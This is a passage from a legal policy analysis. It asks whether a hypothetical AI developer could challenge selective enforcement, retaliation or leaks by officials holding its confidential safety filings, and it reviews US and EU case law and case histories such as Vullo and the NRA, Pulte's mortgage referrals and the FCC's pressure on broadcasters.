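Larkfield has a better case if it challenges the action against itself. A defendant who claims selective prosecution argues that the government singled him out for a forbidden reason, such as his race or speech, and he can win even if he is guilty.

The best-known attempt to prove selective prosecution also involved self-reported violations. David Wayte refused to register for the draft in 1980 and wrote to the President and the Selective Service System to say so. Selective Service put his letters in a file of men who had reported themselves or been reported by others, and for a time the government prosecuted only men in that file. An estimated 674,000 men had failed to register. Selective Service sent 286 names to the Justice Department, and 13 of those men were under indictment when the trial judge considered Wayte's case. The Justice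 Department had predicted in a memorandum that the policy would mostly catch vocal opponents of registration.

In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a policy of prosecuting only those draft non-registrants who had reported themselves or been reported by others. A claimant must show both that a policy had a discriminatory effect and that officials adopted it for a discriminatory purpose. It is not enough that officials knew the policy would burden critics. They must have chosen it at least partly because it would. The majority also stressed that the government had treated all the reported men alike. It wrote to them, sent FBI agents to urge them to register, and dropped the matter if they did, after which they could protest as much as they liked.

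An Attorney General who sues developers only over what they report about themselves would therefore be fairly safe from legal challenge, even though this policy is hardest on the most candid companies. The majority feared that any other rule would let an offender gain immunity by confessing and calling the confession a protest. Larkfield's case is different because it objects that the Attorney General singled out one company among those that had filed, and because Larkfield criticized the Governor separately from its filing.

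A claim of that kind has succeeded. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in the same case, *U.S. v. Wayte*, contrasted Wayte with William Steele, whom the government had prosecuted in Hawaii for refusing to answer the census. Steele, who had campaigned against the census, found six other people who had refused but had not been prosecuted, and the court threw out his conviction in 1972.

Steele could look for his six among his neighbours, but defendants who need the government's own records face a further obstacle. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant must produce some evidence that officials spared similar people before a court will order the government to open its files. In that case, several black defendants charged with dealing crack cocaine said that federal prosecutors had chosen them because of their race. They offered a list of 24 similar cases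 that a public defender's office had closed in 1991, all with black defendants. The trial judge ordered prosecutors to explain how they chose their cases, but the Supreme Court reversed the order because the list did not identify anyone of another race whom prosecutors could have charged and had not. In a death penalty case in 2002, the Court repeated that a defendant also needs some evidence of intent to discriminate.

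The Court insisted that this was possible and pointed to an 1886 case in which San Francisco had refused permits for laundries in wooden buildings to 200 Chinese applicants and granted them to 80 non-Chinese applicants. That comparison was probably easier to make because laundries are visible from the street. The Court suggested that the crack defendants look for people of other races whom California had prosecuted and whom federal officers had known about but not charged. It left open whether a defendant needs comparisons when prosecutors admit a discriminatory motive.

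### Retaliation when the violation is real

Larkfield's other claim is that the government retaliated against it for speaking. *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (Calvert 2026) lists the elements of such a claim in discussing Anthropic's suit against the Department of War: the company engaged in protected speech, it suffered a material harm, and the speech was a substantial or motivating factor in causing that harm. Attacking the Governor's AI policy on television is protected, and a lawsuit or a fine is clearly a harm, so the dispute would be about whether the speech caused the harm.

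In an ordinary case, officials can still win by proving they would have done the same thing anyway. Larkfield's 26-day lapse gives them an obvious way to prove this.

The rule is harsher when the harm is a criminal charge. William Moore ran a company that made machines for reading addresses on mail. In the 1980s he lobbied Congress against the Postal Service's preferred technology. He did so reportedly after the Postmaster General had asked him to keep quiet, and he won the argument. The Postal Service then gave a competitor the contract, worth at least $250 million. Postal inspectors investigated Moore and pressed a reluctant prosecutor's office to charge him. After six weeks of trial, the judge acquitted him for lack of evidence. Moore sued the inspectors, and an appeals court thought his evidence of their motive came close to a "smoking gun".

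He still lost in the Supreme Court in *Hartman v. Moore* (2006). The majority held that anyone who claims a retaliatory prosecution must prove that the charge lacked *probable cause*, meaning a reasonable basis. It reasoned that the inspectors held the grudge but a prosecutor made the decision, so a court needs something to connect the inspectors' motive to the prosecutor's act. In California and New York, the Attorney General is separate from the office that receives the filings. That separation protects Larkfield, but under the same reasoning it would also make it harder for the company to prove that a case against it was political.

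Justice Ginsburg objected that officials with a grudge could now act "cost free" as long as they found barely enough evidence to persuade a prosecutor. A confidential filing makes her objection more serious, because the developer itself supplies the evidence. In line 3 of its summary, Larkfield admits switching on a safeguard 26 days late. That admission would likely establish probable cause on its own if the test applied.

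The Court extended the rule to arrests in 2019, partly because speech is often a legitimate consideration for an officer (Justia, *Nieves v. Bartlett*, 2019). An Attorney General likewise has to read what a developer says. Larkfield's public announcement that all its safeguards were in place is protected speech if it was honest but a possible violation if it was misleading.

This time the Court made an exception for people with objective evidence that officers leave alone similar people who have not engaged in the same sort of speech. Probable cause does not defeat their claims. Nahmod Law's *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019) explains that police have such wide discretion over minor offences that they could easily use it against critics. Chandra Law discusses the Court's example of officers arresting a critic of the police for jaywalking at a crossing where everyone jaywalks. If nearly every developer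 misses some deadline, officials could similarly use late filing as a reason to punish only their critics.

The Supreme Court made the exception easier to use in *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024). Sylvia Gonzalez, a city councillor in Texas, had backed a petition against the city manager. Officials had her arrested under a law against tampering with government records for putting the petition among her own papers. A lower court required her to name people who had mishandled a petition in the same way without being arrested. The justices ruled that objective evidence was enough, according to the Free Speech Center's *Gonzalez v. Trevino*. She had surveyed ten years of arrests under the law and found none for conduct like hers.

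Ten years without a similar case suggests that officials usually ignore such conduct. Criminal Legal News' *SCOTUS Clarifies Nieves Exception* notes that this inference is stronger when the law is old and the conduct is not new. AI reporting laws are too recent to support the same inference. When the first developer is sued under New York's act, the lack of earlier cases will not be evidence that officials usually ignore the conduct, because they will have had little time to bring any.

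### Civil fines

The cases about probable cause concern prosecutions and arrests, while the AI acts provide for civil penalties. The scope of the rule is disputed even for arrests. Justice Alito, according to Oyez, thinks it covers every claim of retaliatory arrest. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, argued in the same case that it covers only warrantless arrests.

The Supreme Court has not decided which test applies to a civil fine. In *Lozman v. Riviera Beach* (2018), it described two candidates, one from a case about a teacher whom a school board declined to rehire and the other from *Hartman*. In *DeMartini v. Town of Gulf Stream* (2019), a federal appeal court chose something close to the *Hartman* test. It held that a Florida town had a defence to a claim that it had sued in retaliation, because it had reasonable grounds for its civil suit. Other courts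 need not follow that decision, and a court could reasonably apply either test to a fine for a late report. The table applies each test to Larkfield.

| Test | What Larkfield would have to show | What follows if it did break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Selective prosecution | Officials spared similar violators, and chose Larkfield because of its speech | It can still win |
| Ordinary retaliation | Its speech helped to motivate the action | Officials win if they prove they would have acted anyway |
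| Retaliatory prosecution (*Hartman*) | Officials had no probable cause | It will usually lose |
| Retaliatory arrest (*Nieves*) | Officials had no probable cause, or there is objective evidence that they spare others | It can win only through the exception |

Larkfield would also have difficulty finding an official it could sue for damages. Prosecutors have absolute immunity from damages for deciding to bring a charge. In *Butz v. Economou* (1978), the Supreme Court gave the same protection to agency officials who start regulatory proceedings, in a suit by a commodities dealer who believed that the Department of Agriculture had pursued him for criticising it. Larkfield could more easily seek damages from a state aide who had pressed the Attorney General to act. Federal officials are now largely protected, because in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Court refused to allow damages suits against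 them for retaliation against speech. A court can still order officials to stop, and Larkfield can raise the government's motive as a defence when the state sues it.

### The missing comparison

Suppose that in 2028 the New York Attorney General sues Larkfield, an AI developer, for reporting an incident nine days late, and a court fines it $1 million. Larkfield's chief executive had attacked the Governor on television a month before the suit. A rival's former engineer tells Larkfield that two other developers reported similar incidents just as late and heard nothing from the Attorney General.

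The engineer's story is weak evidence, because in *Armstrong* the Supreme Court dismissed as hearsay and anecdote an affidavit that repeated what an employee of a drug treatment centre had told a lawyer. Larkfield could turn to New York's first annual report, which is due that year. If it gives a total of five incident reports and the Attorney General has filed one lawsuit, four reports did not lead to a lawsuit. But a report filed on time is not a violation, so Larkfield needs to know whether any of the four was late, and anonymised totals may not include that.

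The developer therefore needs its rivals' filings to show that officials spared those rivals, but it may have to show this before it can see the filings.

Unlike the crack defendants in *Armstrong*, a party to a civil case can usually demand relevant documents once its claim has survived a motion to dismiss. An exemption from public-records law does not ordinarily prevent a judge from ordering officials to produce them. The state would argue that the stricter rule from *Armstrong* should apply here too. It would have some support, because one of the rulings the Court cited with approval there involved the Securities and Exchange Commission, a civil regulator.

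If the judge agreed with Larkfield, a protective order limiting who may see the rivals' reports and how they may use them could address most of the confidentiality concerns. The judge could let only Larkfield's outside lawyers read the reports, or could review them privately. For each report, Larkfield would need only a short description of the incident, the dates the developer discovered and reported it, and what the Attorney General did next. Rivals would probably still object, but a table of this information with the names removed would reveal little of commercial value.

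Officials may also refuse to cooperate. In Wayte's case, the judge once ordered the government to hand over only two sentences and three paragraphs from three documents, and the government claimed privilege. It later refused to comply with a broader order and asked the judge to dismiss the charges so that it could appeal. Justice Marshall, dissenting from the Supreme Court's ruling, thought Wayte had earned the right to see the documents. The majority said Wayte had not raised that question.

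An inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside government, can read all the files without a lawsuit. New York's inspector general has authority over agencies whose heads the Governor appoints, including the department that will receive the filings. But the Governor also appoints the inspector general, who has no authority over the Attorney General, the official who chooses whom to sue. At the federal level, the President can dismiss inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. An inspector general's report can embarrass officials and give Larkfield the evidence it lacks, but an inspector general cannot cancel a fine.

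The problem may shrink once developers in Illinois begin publishing their redacted audits in 2028. A violation that appears in an audit but led to no lawsuit is the kind of comparison Larkfield is looking for, at least for similar violations in Illinois.

### Leaks

A leak is easier to recognise than selective enforcement, because a confidential page in a newspaper is evident without comparing cases, but the leaker is harder to identify. The law on leaks also varies a good deal depending on who employs the leaker.

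| | Whom the rule covers | What the leaker risks | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Secrets Act | Federal officers and employees | A fine, up to a year in prison, loss of the job | Ask a court to block a planned release |
| California | State and local officials | A misdemeanour charge if the leak was for money; otherwise mainly workplace discipline | Complain to the employer or the State Auditor |
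| New York | State officers and employees | A civil penalty of up to $10,000, suspension or removal | Complain to the state ethics commission |
| European Union | EU officials, even after they leave | Discipline, up to dismissal | Sue the EU for damages |

The federal act forbids unauthorised disclosure of a company's trade secrets and of information about its "operations" and "style of work", which might include the safety team's request in line 7. It would bind a federal official who had received a copy of the filing from California, but not the Governor's aide in Sacramento. Larkfield could not use the act to claim damages, because the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under it. A company can ask a judge to stop an agency from releasing documents unlawfully, but this helps only if the company learns of the release in advance.

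Section 1098 of California's Government Code makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential information for financial gain, so it does not cover an aide who leaks to win a vote. State employment rules also forbid unauthorised disclosure, but they leave punishment to the leaker's employer, who may have wanted the leak. New York's Public Officers Law forbids state officials to disclose confidential information, whatever their motive. The Governor and other elected officials nominate members of the ethics commission that enforces it.

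A company that wants compensation in the United States has to rely on the Constitution. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe payment if it discloses trade secrets that a company submitted under a promise of confidentiality. This could cover the technical parts of a filing, but an embarrassing disagreement among staff is not a trade secret. Larkfield could instead call the leak retaliation, but some courts are reluctant to treat an official's words as punishment. In *Suarez Corp. v. McGraw* (2000), a marketing company had criticised West Virginia's Attorney General and objected to what his office then said about it. The appeal court held that an official's statements count as retaliation only if they involve a threat or coercion, or disclose humiliating personal details. An explicit threat to leak would therefore be easier to challenge than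 a leak without one. The Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats to suppress speech.

Any of these claims would require identifying the leaker. An office that logs every reader of a summary, or gives each reader a slightly different copy, could quickly narrow the list of suspects. But Larkfield cannot see the office's logs without a lawsuit or a cooperative investigator. The reporter would know who the leaker is, but California and New York have strong laws that protect journalists who refuse to identify a confidential source.

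European law largely avoids this difficulty, because the company sues the institution. Besides the duty of confidentiality in Article 78 of the AI Act, EU officials owe a general duty of professional secrecy under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which specifically mentions information about businesses. Neither article sets a penalty. A company has five years to sue the EU, and must prove a sufficiently serious breach, actual damage and a direct link between them. If a national authority leaked the filing, the company would have to sue in that country's courts.

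Such a claim succeeded in *Franchet and Byk v Commission* (2008). Yves Franchet ran Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and Daniel Byk was one of his directors. The EU's anti-fraud office investigated them over suspected financial irregularities, and details reached the press. The two men could not prove who had leaked them. The court accepted that claimants normally have to prove this. But it held that if a leak could have had several sources and the institution, which is best placed to explain it, offers no evidence, the remaining doubt counts against the institution. An American court would be much less likely to help Larkfield in this way.

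The two men had asked for €1 million and received €56,000 between them, about five years after newspapers widely reported the affair. Companies have not done better. In *Idromacchine v Commission* (2011), an Italian manufacturer won €20,000 because the Commission had breached professional secrecy by publishing damaging claims about it. A developer that could prove lost sales might recover far more, but it would have to separate the effect of the leak from other influences on its sales.

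### Whether the rules deter anyone

In *Hartman*, the Supreme Court counted fewer than two dozen damages suits for retaliatory prosecution that had come squarely before the federal appeals courts in 25 years. One explanation is that officials seldom retaliate this way, because their lawyers warn them against it and a lawsuit would force them to hand over their messages and testify under oath. An official who leaks also risks a career for a small political advantage. The other explanation is that victims don't sue because they know they will lose. The low count is consistent with both explanations, so it is weak evidence for either.

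A lawsuit can take decades. Moore was indicted in 1988 and filed suit in 1991, and his case was still before the D.C. Circuit (2013) more than two decades later. A remedy that slow would offer little reassurance to a company deciding this week whether to testify against a bill, and if the company stayed silent, it would have nothing to sue over.

Courts can act much faster when officials explain themselves in public. Calvert describes how Anthropic won a preliminary order about a month after its negotiations with the Department of War collapsed, partly because officials' social media posts tied the company's punishment to its public statements. A second court refused emergency relief in a related case. The law therefore deters open threats and boasts reasonably well, but it only weakly deters an Attorney General who picks a real violation from the file, sues over it and never mentions the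 television interview.

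## Case histories: officials who chose whom to pursue

Regulators of insurance, mortgages, broadcasting and banking have all been accused of choosing targets for political reasons. The same four questions apply to each case. Did the officials hold records that the public could not see? Was the violation real? Did politics affect how the officials treated the company or person? What happened to the officials afterwards? The question about politics is usually the hardest to answer because most of these disputes ended before anyone had to testify about motives.

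### The insurance regulator and the gun lobby

Maria Vullo headed New York's Department of Financial Services under Governor Andrew Cuomo. She could investigate any insurer or bank doing business in the state, bring civil charges against it and settle them. The National Rifle Association (NRA), an American gun-rights group, offered its members insurance, which the broker Lockton administered and Chubb and Lloyd's of London underwrote.

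In October 2017 the department began to investigate one of these policies, Carry Guard. According to the Second Circuit's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2025), the most recent appeal ruling in the case, the policy covered New Yorkers who injured or killed someone with a gun, even if they had acted intentionally or used more force than self-defence allows. The NRA was also promoting insurance without the licence New York requires. The appeal judges wrote that the Manhattan district attorney's office had alerted the department, but the summary of the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in the same case traces the investigation to a tip from a gun-control group. Both could be true if the group went to the prosecutors first.

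The investigation found real violations, though political opponents may have started it. Lockton, Chubb and Lloyd's all admitted the violations in 2018 in consent orders (settlements in which a company accepts penalties and conditions). Lockton paid $7 million and Chubb $1.3 million. The NRA has conceded in court that the insurance was illegal.

The dispute is about what Vullo offered during the investigation. On 14 February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, and public anger at the NRA grew. The NRA alleges that Vullo met senior Lloyd's executives privately on 27 February and went through technical infractions in the market for "affinity" insurance, meaning policies that an organisation endorses for its members. The infractions were unrelated to the NRA. She allegedly said that the department would be "less interested" in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped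 insuring gun groups.

Lloyd's allegedly agreed to scale back its business with the NRA and to tell its syndicates, the groups of investors that underwrite its policies, to stop covering firearms. In return, the department would take action only against the syndicates that had served the NRA and would ignore others that had written similar policies.

Such a deal would be unusually explicit selective enforcement, because the regulator would tell the company in one conversation what it would gain by complying. She could also write her leniency into a signed settlement, which a leaker cannot do with a promise of silence.

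Vullo also applied pressure in public. On 19 April 2018 she sent letters to insurers and banks encouraging them to review any relationships with the NRA and manage the "reputational risks". In a press release from the Governor the same day, she urged them to join the companies that had already cut ties. The letters did not mention the investigation. Lockton and Chubb signed their consent orders within three weeks, and Lloyd's announced on 9 May that it would stop insuring the NRA.

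Vullo's lawyers, Katyal, Havemann and Alekseyeva (2025), write in *Brief in Opposition* that she "vehemently denies" that the February meeting took place or that she ever made a threat. They also offer another explanation for the companies' actions. Airlines and car-rental firms, which her department did not regulate, dropped their NRA discounts within days of the shooting. Lockton announced its break with the NRA on 26 February, the day before the alleged meeting, and Lloyd's could not sell these policies in New York without a licensed broker. But the NRA says Lockton's chairman told it by telephone that he wanted to keep its business but feared losing his licence.

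No court has heard witnesses on these claims because the case never got past a motion to dismiss. At that stage, judges assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true and ask whether they would amount to a violation. The table separates what is established from what is not.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The NRA-endorsed insurance broke New York law | Admitted by the three companies and conceded by the NRA |
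| The NRA promoted insurance without a licence | The department's finding; the NRA accepted penalties in its own consent order in 2020, after Vullo had left |
| Vullo publicly urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the NRA | Documented in her letters and the press release |
| Lloyd's had committed other infractions unrelated to the NRA | Alleged, without details |
| Vullo offered to overlook those infractions if Lloyd's dropped gun groups | Alleged; she denies it |
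| Lloyd's dropped the NRA because of the offer | Alleged; her side points to the shooting and the loss of the broker |
| Vullo violated the First Amendment | Plausibly alleged, according to the Supreme Court; never decided |

In the settlements, the insurers agreed not to provide any NRA-endorsed programme, even a lawful one. A penalty that goes beyond the violation suggests that the regulator wanted more than compliance. Vullo's side attributes the condition to the NRA's lack of a licence, which is reasonable for policies that the NRA would promote and earn money from.

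In May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA had a plausible case. It held that an official may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to stop doing business with it, but may not use the power of her office to punish or suppress its speech, even through another company. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, the justices considered Vullo's authority over Lloyd's, what she allegedly said and how Lloyd's reacted. It made no difference whether her words amounted to a threat or an inducement, and the illegality of the insurance did not protect her.

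The last point helps a company like Larkfield. If an official offered to overlook Larkfield's late safeguard provided it stopped criticising the Governor, the official could not defend the offer by showing that the safeguard was late.

The NRA still lost. When the case returned to the Second Circuit in 2025, the judges gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had made it clear that their conduct was unlawful. Those earlier cases concerned pressure on people who carried someone else's message, such as a book distributor, a local newspaper and a billboard company, whereas insurers do not carry the NRA's message. The judges added that three members of their court had seen no violation in 2022, so it would make little sense to expect Vullo to have seen one in 2018. A trial judge had already dismissed the selective enforcement claim on grounds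 of absolute immunity. On 23 February 2026, nearly eight years after the NRA sued, the Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

A later official could not easily rely on the same defence, because the 2024 ruling made the law clearer. Larkfield would also be in a better position than the NRA if officials punished it directly for its own speech, since courts had forbidden that long before 2018. Absolute immunity would still be an obstacle to damages.

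New York's AI filings will go to Vullo's former department. Its superintendent will have less power over developers than Vullo had over insurers, because only the Attorney General can sue developers under the RAISE Act. To offer Larkfield the deal that Vullo allegedly offered Lloyd's, the superintendent would need the Attorney General to cooperate or would have to convince Larkfield that the Attorney General would follow the department's advice.

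### The housing regulator and his president's opponents

Bill Pulte became director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency in March 2025. The agency oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders and so hold the loan files of millions of Americans. That year Pulte asked the Justice Department to investigate four people for alleged mortgage fraud: Letitia James, the Attorney General of New York; Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California; Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve; and Eric Swalwell, a Democratic congressman.

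The main accusation was that James, Schiff, Swalwell and Cook had misdescribed how they would use a home, typically by calling it a main residence, which usually brings a lower mortgage rate. All four denied wrongdoing, and all four had been in conflict with President Trump. James had sued Trump's companies for fraud and won more than $450 million in 2024, though an appeal court later threw out the penalty. Schiff and Swalwell had each helped to prosecute him in an impeachment trial. Cook belonged to the central bank, which had refused to cut interest rates as fast as Trump wanted.

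Both these loan records and safety filings contain evidence that people supply against themselves, and an agency has access to it for reasons unrelated to politics. But the loan records describe individuals, while a safety filing describes a company. Homeowners also sign mortgage papers to get a loan and do not expect a political appointee to read them, whereas a developer knows that officials will read its summary.

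How Pulte obtained the records is disputed. His agency says it receives tips about suspected fraud from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the 11 Federal Home Loan Banks, and may pass them to law enforcement, according to The MortgagePoint's *FHFA Seeks Direct Authority to Prosecute Mortgage Fraud* (2026). If the names reached Pulte that way, he chose which tips to promote but did not seek out the people. His critics suspect that he picked the people first and then looked for their records. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has been examining whether he misused his position to obtain the mortgage information of Trump's opponents. Mother Jones' *Bill Pulte said he was cracking down on fraud* (2026) described the inquiry as still under way in October 2026, and no findings were public.

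Pulte has said that he refers suspected fraud regardless of party and that these four cases were part of a much wider crackdown. *Pulte, FHFA fraud crackdown heightens counterparty vetting risks* (Martinez, 2026) reports that the agency barred 51 people from working with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in roughly the first eight months of 2026, already more than in any previous full year. This gives him some support, but the agency issues such bans against people already convicted of fraud, so the record total is little evidence of how he picks people to investigate.

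The only Republican Pulte is reported to have looked into is Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general and now Attorney General. Mother Jones, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says this happened after Blanche criticised Pulte's pursuit of Democrats. Looking into a single Republican, who was also a critic, does little to show that Pulte is impartial.

Outsiders could also find comparable cases, which Larkfield could not. County offices publish mortgage documents, including the borrower's promise to live in the home. In September 2025 the news organisation ProPublica used these records to identify three members of Trump's cabinet who had taken out more than one mortgage on terms meant for a main residence. They denied wrongdoing, and such loans can be legal if the lender knows the facts or the borrower's plans change. Pulte is not known to have referred any of them. Nobody could have made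 this comparison if all the records had been confidential, though it does not prove his motive.

The referrals have produced little in court.

| Person | Referral | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Letitia James | April 2025 | A grand jury indicted her in October 2025. A judge threw out the case in November because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful, and two grand juries then declined to indict her again. |
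| Adam Schiff | May 2025 | No charges by June 2026 |
| Lisa Cook | August 2025 | No charges by June 2026. Trump tried to dismiss her over the allegation, and courts let her stay in office while she challenged the dismissal. |
| Eric Swalwell | November 2025 | He sued Pulte later that month. No charges were reported in the months that followed. |

James had asked the court to dismiss her case as a vindictive and selective prosecution. The ruling on the prosecutor's appointment ended the case before the judge had to decide whether it was politically motivated. The indictment focused on a different house from the one at the centre of Pulte's referral, which suggests that a referral can be useful to prosecutors even when its evidence is not.

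Cook's case shows how a referral can harm someone even without a criminal charge. The law allows a President to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor only "for cause", and Pulte's letter gave Trump a stated cause within days. Pulte posted the allegations on social media, made no private threat and sought no concession, so his conduct resembles punishment more than blackmail. Other officials with mortgages could still infer that they might be targeted too.

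Pulte can refer a case, but prosecutors must decide to bring it and a grand jury must agree to indict, which has limited what he could achieve. In June 2026 his agency asked Congress for the power to bring mortgage-fraud cases itself, saying that its existing powers were "indirect or limited". A regulator that can both search the files and sue over them can start a case without first persuading anyone else that it is sound.

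The agency's inspector general was a weaker check. On 30 September 2026 Pulte announced deep cuts to the office, which investigates both mortgage fraud and his own agency. Its acting deputy head, James Hodge, told Congress that he would have to lay off about 40 investigators and that the office could no longer pursue criminal cases. Martinez (2026), in *FHFA OIG says budget cuts will eliminate criminal probes*, reported that the cuts would essentially end its enforcement work. Pulte said that the office cost more, as a share of agency spending, than comparable ones elsewhere. The office was reportedly investigating him at the time. Whatever his reason, the cuts fit poorly with his claim to be cracking down on mortgage fraud, and they show that an official may control the budget of the watchdog meant to examine his files.

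### Broadcasters and their licences

American television stations need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission, which must find that they serve the "public interest" before renewing it. The phrase is vague enough that an official can threaten a station without knowing any secrets about it.

On 15 September 1972, while the *Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate burglary, President Nixon told two aides that the newspaper would have "damnable, damnable problems". He noted that its parent company owned television stations and would have to get the licences renewed. His office recording system captured the conversation. Within four months, groups of local investors had filed four licence challenges against the company's two Florida stations, three against the Jacksonville station and one against the Miami station. Some of the challengers had ties to Nixon, including a man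 who had raised money for his campaign in Florida.

The law at the time let anyone compete for an expiring licence, and the challengers presented themselves as local citizens who could run the stations better. Nobody has proved that the White House organised them. The recording shows that Nixon wanted the *Post* to have trouble with its licences, and it did, but his friends may have acted on their own initiative or seen a chance to profit.

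The company kept both licences, but Katharine Graham, its publisher, wrote in her memoir that defending them took about two and a half years and cost more than $1 million. The share price fell by more than half in the same period, although the whole stock market was falling for part of it. The *Post* kept reporting on Watergate, and Nixon resigned in 1974 because of the scandal. He faced no separate penalty over the licences.

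Brendan Carr, whom Trump made chairman of the commission in January 2025, has applied pressure much more openly. Within days of his appointment, the commission revived complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC stations about their coverage of the 2024 election. Carr's predecessor had dismissed all three, along with a petition against a Fox station, and Carr's commission left the Fox dismissal in place. The commission said the three complaints had been dismissed too early, on an insufficient record. The four cases were not perfectly comparable, since the Fox petition also concerned the company's false claims about the 2020 election, but the three revived complaints were against the networks Trump had attacked.

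The CBS complaint concerned a *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in that election. CBS had broadcast different parts of one answer on two programmes. The commission demanded the unedited footage and transcript, and published them after CBS handed them over. CBS said the material showed ordinary editing. This case is fairly close to an official using a company's private records against it, except that the official here asked for the records publicly and released them under his own name.

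CBS's parent company, Paramount, needed the commission's approval for a merger at the time. In July 2025 it paid $16 million to settle a private lawsuit that Trump had brought over the interview, and the commission approved the merger later that month. Both Paramount and Carr denied any connection. If the pending merger did influence Paramount, the commission had leverage because it could delay the decision, and it needed no record of a violation to do so.

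Carr came closest to an explicit threat that September. The comedian Jimmy Kimmel had commented on ABC about the political reaction to the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. In a podcast interview, Carr said that companies could deal with this "the easy way or the hard way" and suggested that the commission might act. Within hours, a large owner of local stations, which also needed approval for a merger, said it would stop showing Kimmel's programme, and ABC suspended it. After a public outcry, ABC brought the programme back within a week. Carr said that he had not threatened anyone's licence, that the stations had made their own business decisions and that broadcasters owe the public duties that other media do not. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, compared the remark to a mobster's threat, but Carr kept his job.

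In January 2026 the commission's staff warned broadcasters not to assume that talk shows were exempt from a rule requiring equal airtime for rival election candidates. Carr presented this as applying a law that Congress had passed long ago. The next month Stephen Colbert, a comedian with a CBS programme, said that the network's lawyers had stopped him from broadcasting an interview with a Democratic Senate candidate. CBS said that it had given him legal advice but had not forbidden the interview, which he put on YouTube. If Colbert's account is right, a warning about how officials might read an old rule was enough to keep a politician off the air without anyone bringing a case.

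### Banks and their examiners

Bank supervision is probably the closest established parallel to confidential safety filings. Government examiners read a bank's internal documents, interview its managers and grade its health from 1 to 5. The grade and the examiners' criticisms are secret, and a bank generally may not publish them without permission. A bank that thinks its regulator has treated it unfairly therefore can't defend itself by publishing the embarrassing page, as Larkfield can. The secrecy helps prevent bank runs, which can start when people learn that examiners doubt a bank.

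Two disputes have arisen over how officials use this private access. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an attempt to stop consumer fraud by cutting off fraudulent merchants from the banks that processed their payments. The department reasoned that a dishonest merchant can change its name overnight but can't easily take customers' money without a bank. It sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment companies. In one early case it accused Four Oaks Bank, in North Carolina, of ignoring clear signs of fraud by a payment processor, and the bank settled for $1.2 million.

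The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and examines many smaller banks, had separately published a list of about 30 types of merchant that it associated with higher risk. The list included both frauds and lawful trades such as payday lending and ammunition sales. Payday lenders and gun dealers complained that banks were closing their accounts, and Republicans in Congress accused officials of using secret pressure to destroy legal businesses they disliked. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, saying people had misunderstood it as a ban.

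Internal investigators found less than the critics had alleged. In 2015 the Justice Department's ethics office found no evidence that its lawyers had set out to harm lawful businesses. The FDIC's inspector general concluded that the agency had played an inconsequential part in the operation, but that some of its officials had strongly opposed payday lending and had pressed banks about it. The Justice Department had ended the operation by 2017. In 2019 the FDIC settled a lawsuit by payday lenders without paying damages, and acknowledged that certain employees had acted inconsistently with its policies.

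The second dispute concerned cryptocurrencies. In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC sent letters to about two dozen banks that offered, or wanted to offer, cryptocurrency services. Many of the letters asked the bank to pause, or not to expand, while the agency reviewed the risks. The FDIC said that it was neither prohibiting nor discouraging these services and wanted to make sure that banks could manage them safely. That concern had some basis, since cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2022 and two banks with many customers in the industry closed in March 2023.

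A pause with no stated end can amount to a refusal. In October 2023 the FDIC's inspector general criticised the agency for not setting a timetable for its reviews or telling banks how they would know a review was over. Outsiders saw the letters only after Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, paid for a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDIC released redacted versions in December 2024 and a much fuller set in February 2025, after a judge objected to the redactions. By then Trump was President and the agency's new acting chairman was Travis Hill, who said that banks' requests had almost always met resistance. The agency soon dropped its requirement that banks give notice before entering the business.

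In both banking cases, officials pressured whole industries rather than punishing anyone's speech, and nobody has shown that they spared a payday lender or a cryptocurrency company for praising the government. This could be called politics, since Democrats were generally more hostile to those industries, or ordinary supervision, since the industries did pose risks to banks. The cases are more relevant for showing how an examiner could use a letter to discourage a bank from serving a lawful business, without alleging a violation. The business's owners might never see the letter that led the bank to close their account.

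### The four answers compared

| Case | Did officials hold non-public records? | Was the violation real? | Did treatment depend on politics? | What happened to the official? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vullo and the NRA | Yes, from an investigation; no confidential filing is known to have played a part | Yes for the NRA's insurance; unproven for the unrelated infractions | Alleged, denied and never tried | Immune from damages; the case ended in 2026 |
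| Pulte's referrals | Yes, individuals' loan files, though some of the documents were public | Not proved against any of the four | The choice of targets suggests it; he denies it | Still in office in October 2026, with an inquiry open |
| Nixon and the *Post*'s licences | None known to have mattered | None established | Nixon wanted it to; no proof that he arranged the challenges | Resigned over Watergate |
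| Carr and the networks | Only CBS's footage, which the commission demanded and published | None established | He reacted openly to what programmes said; he denies a partisan motive | Kept his job |
| Operation Choke Point | Yes, examination files and subpoenaed records | Plausible in some cases, such as Four Oaks | Some officials were hostile to an industry; investigators found no improper plan | No known penalty; the operation ended |
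| FDIC letters on cryptocurrency | Yes, banks' plans and examination files | The letters did not depend on one | Disputed; the target was an industry | No known penalty; successors reversed the policy |

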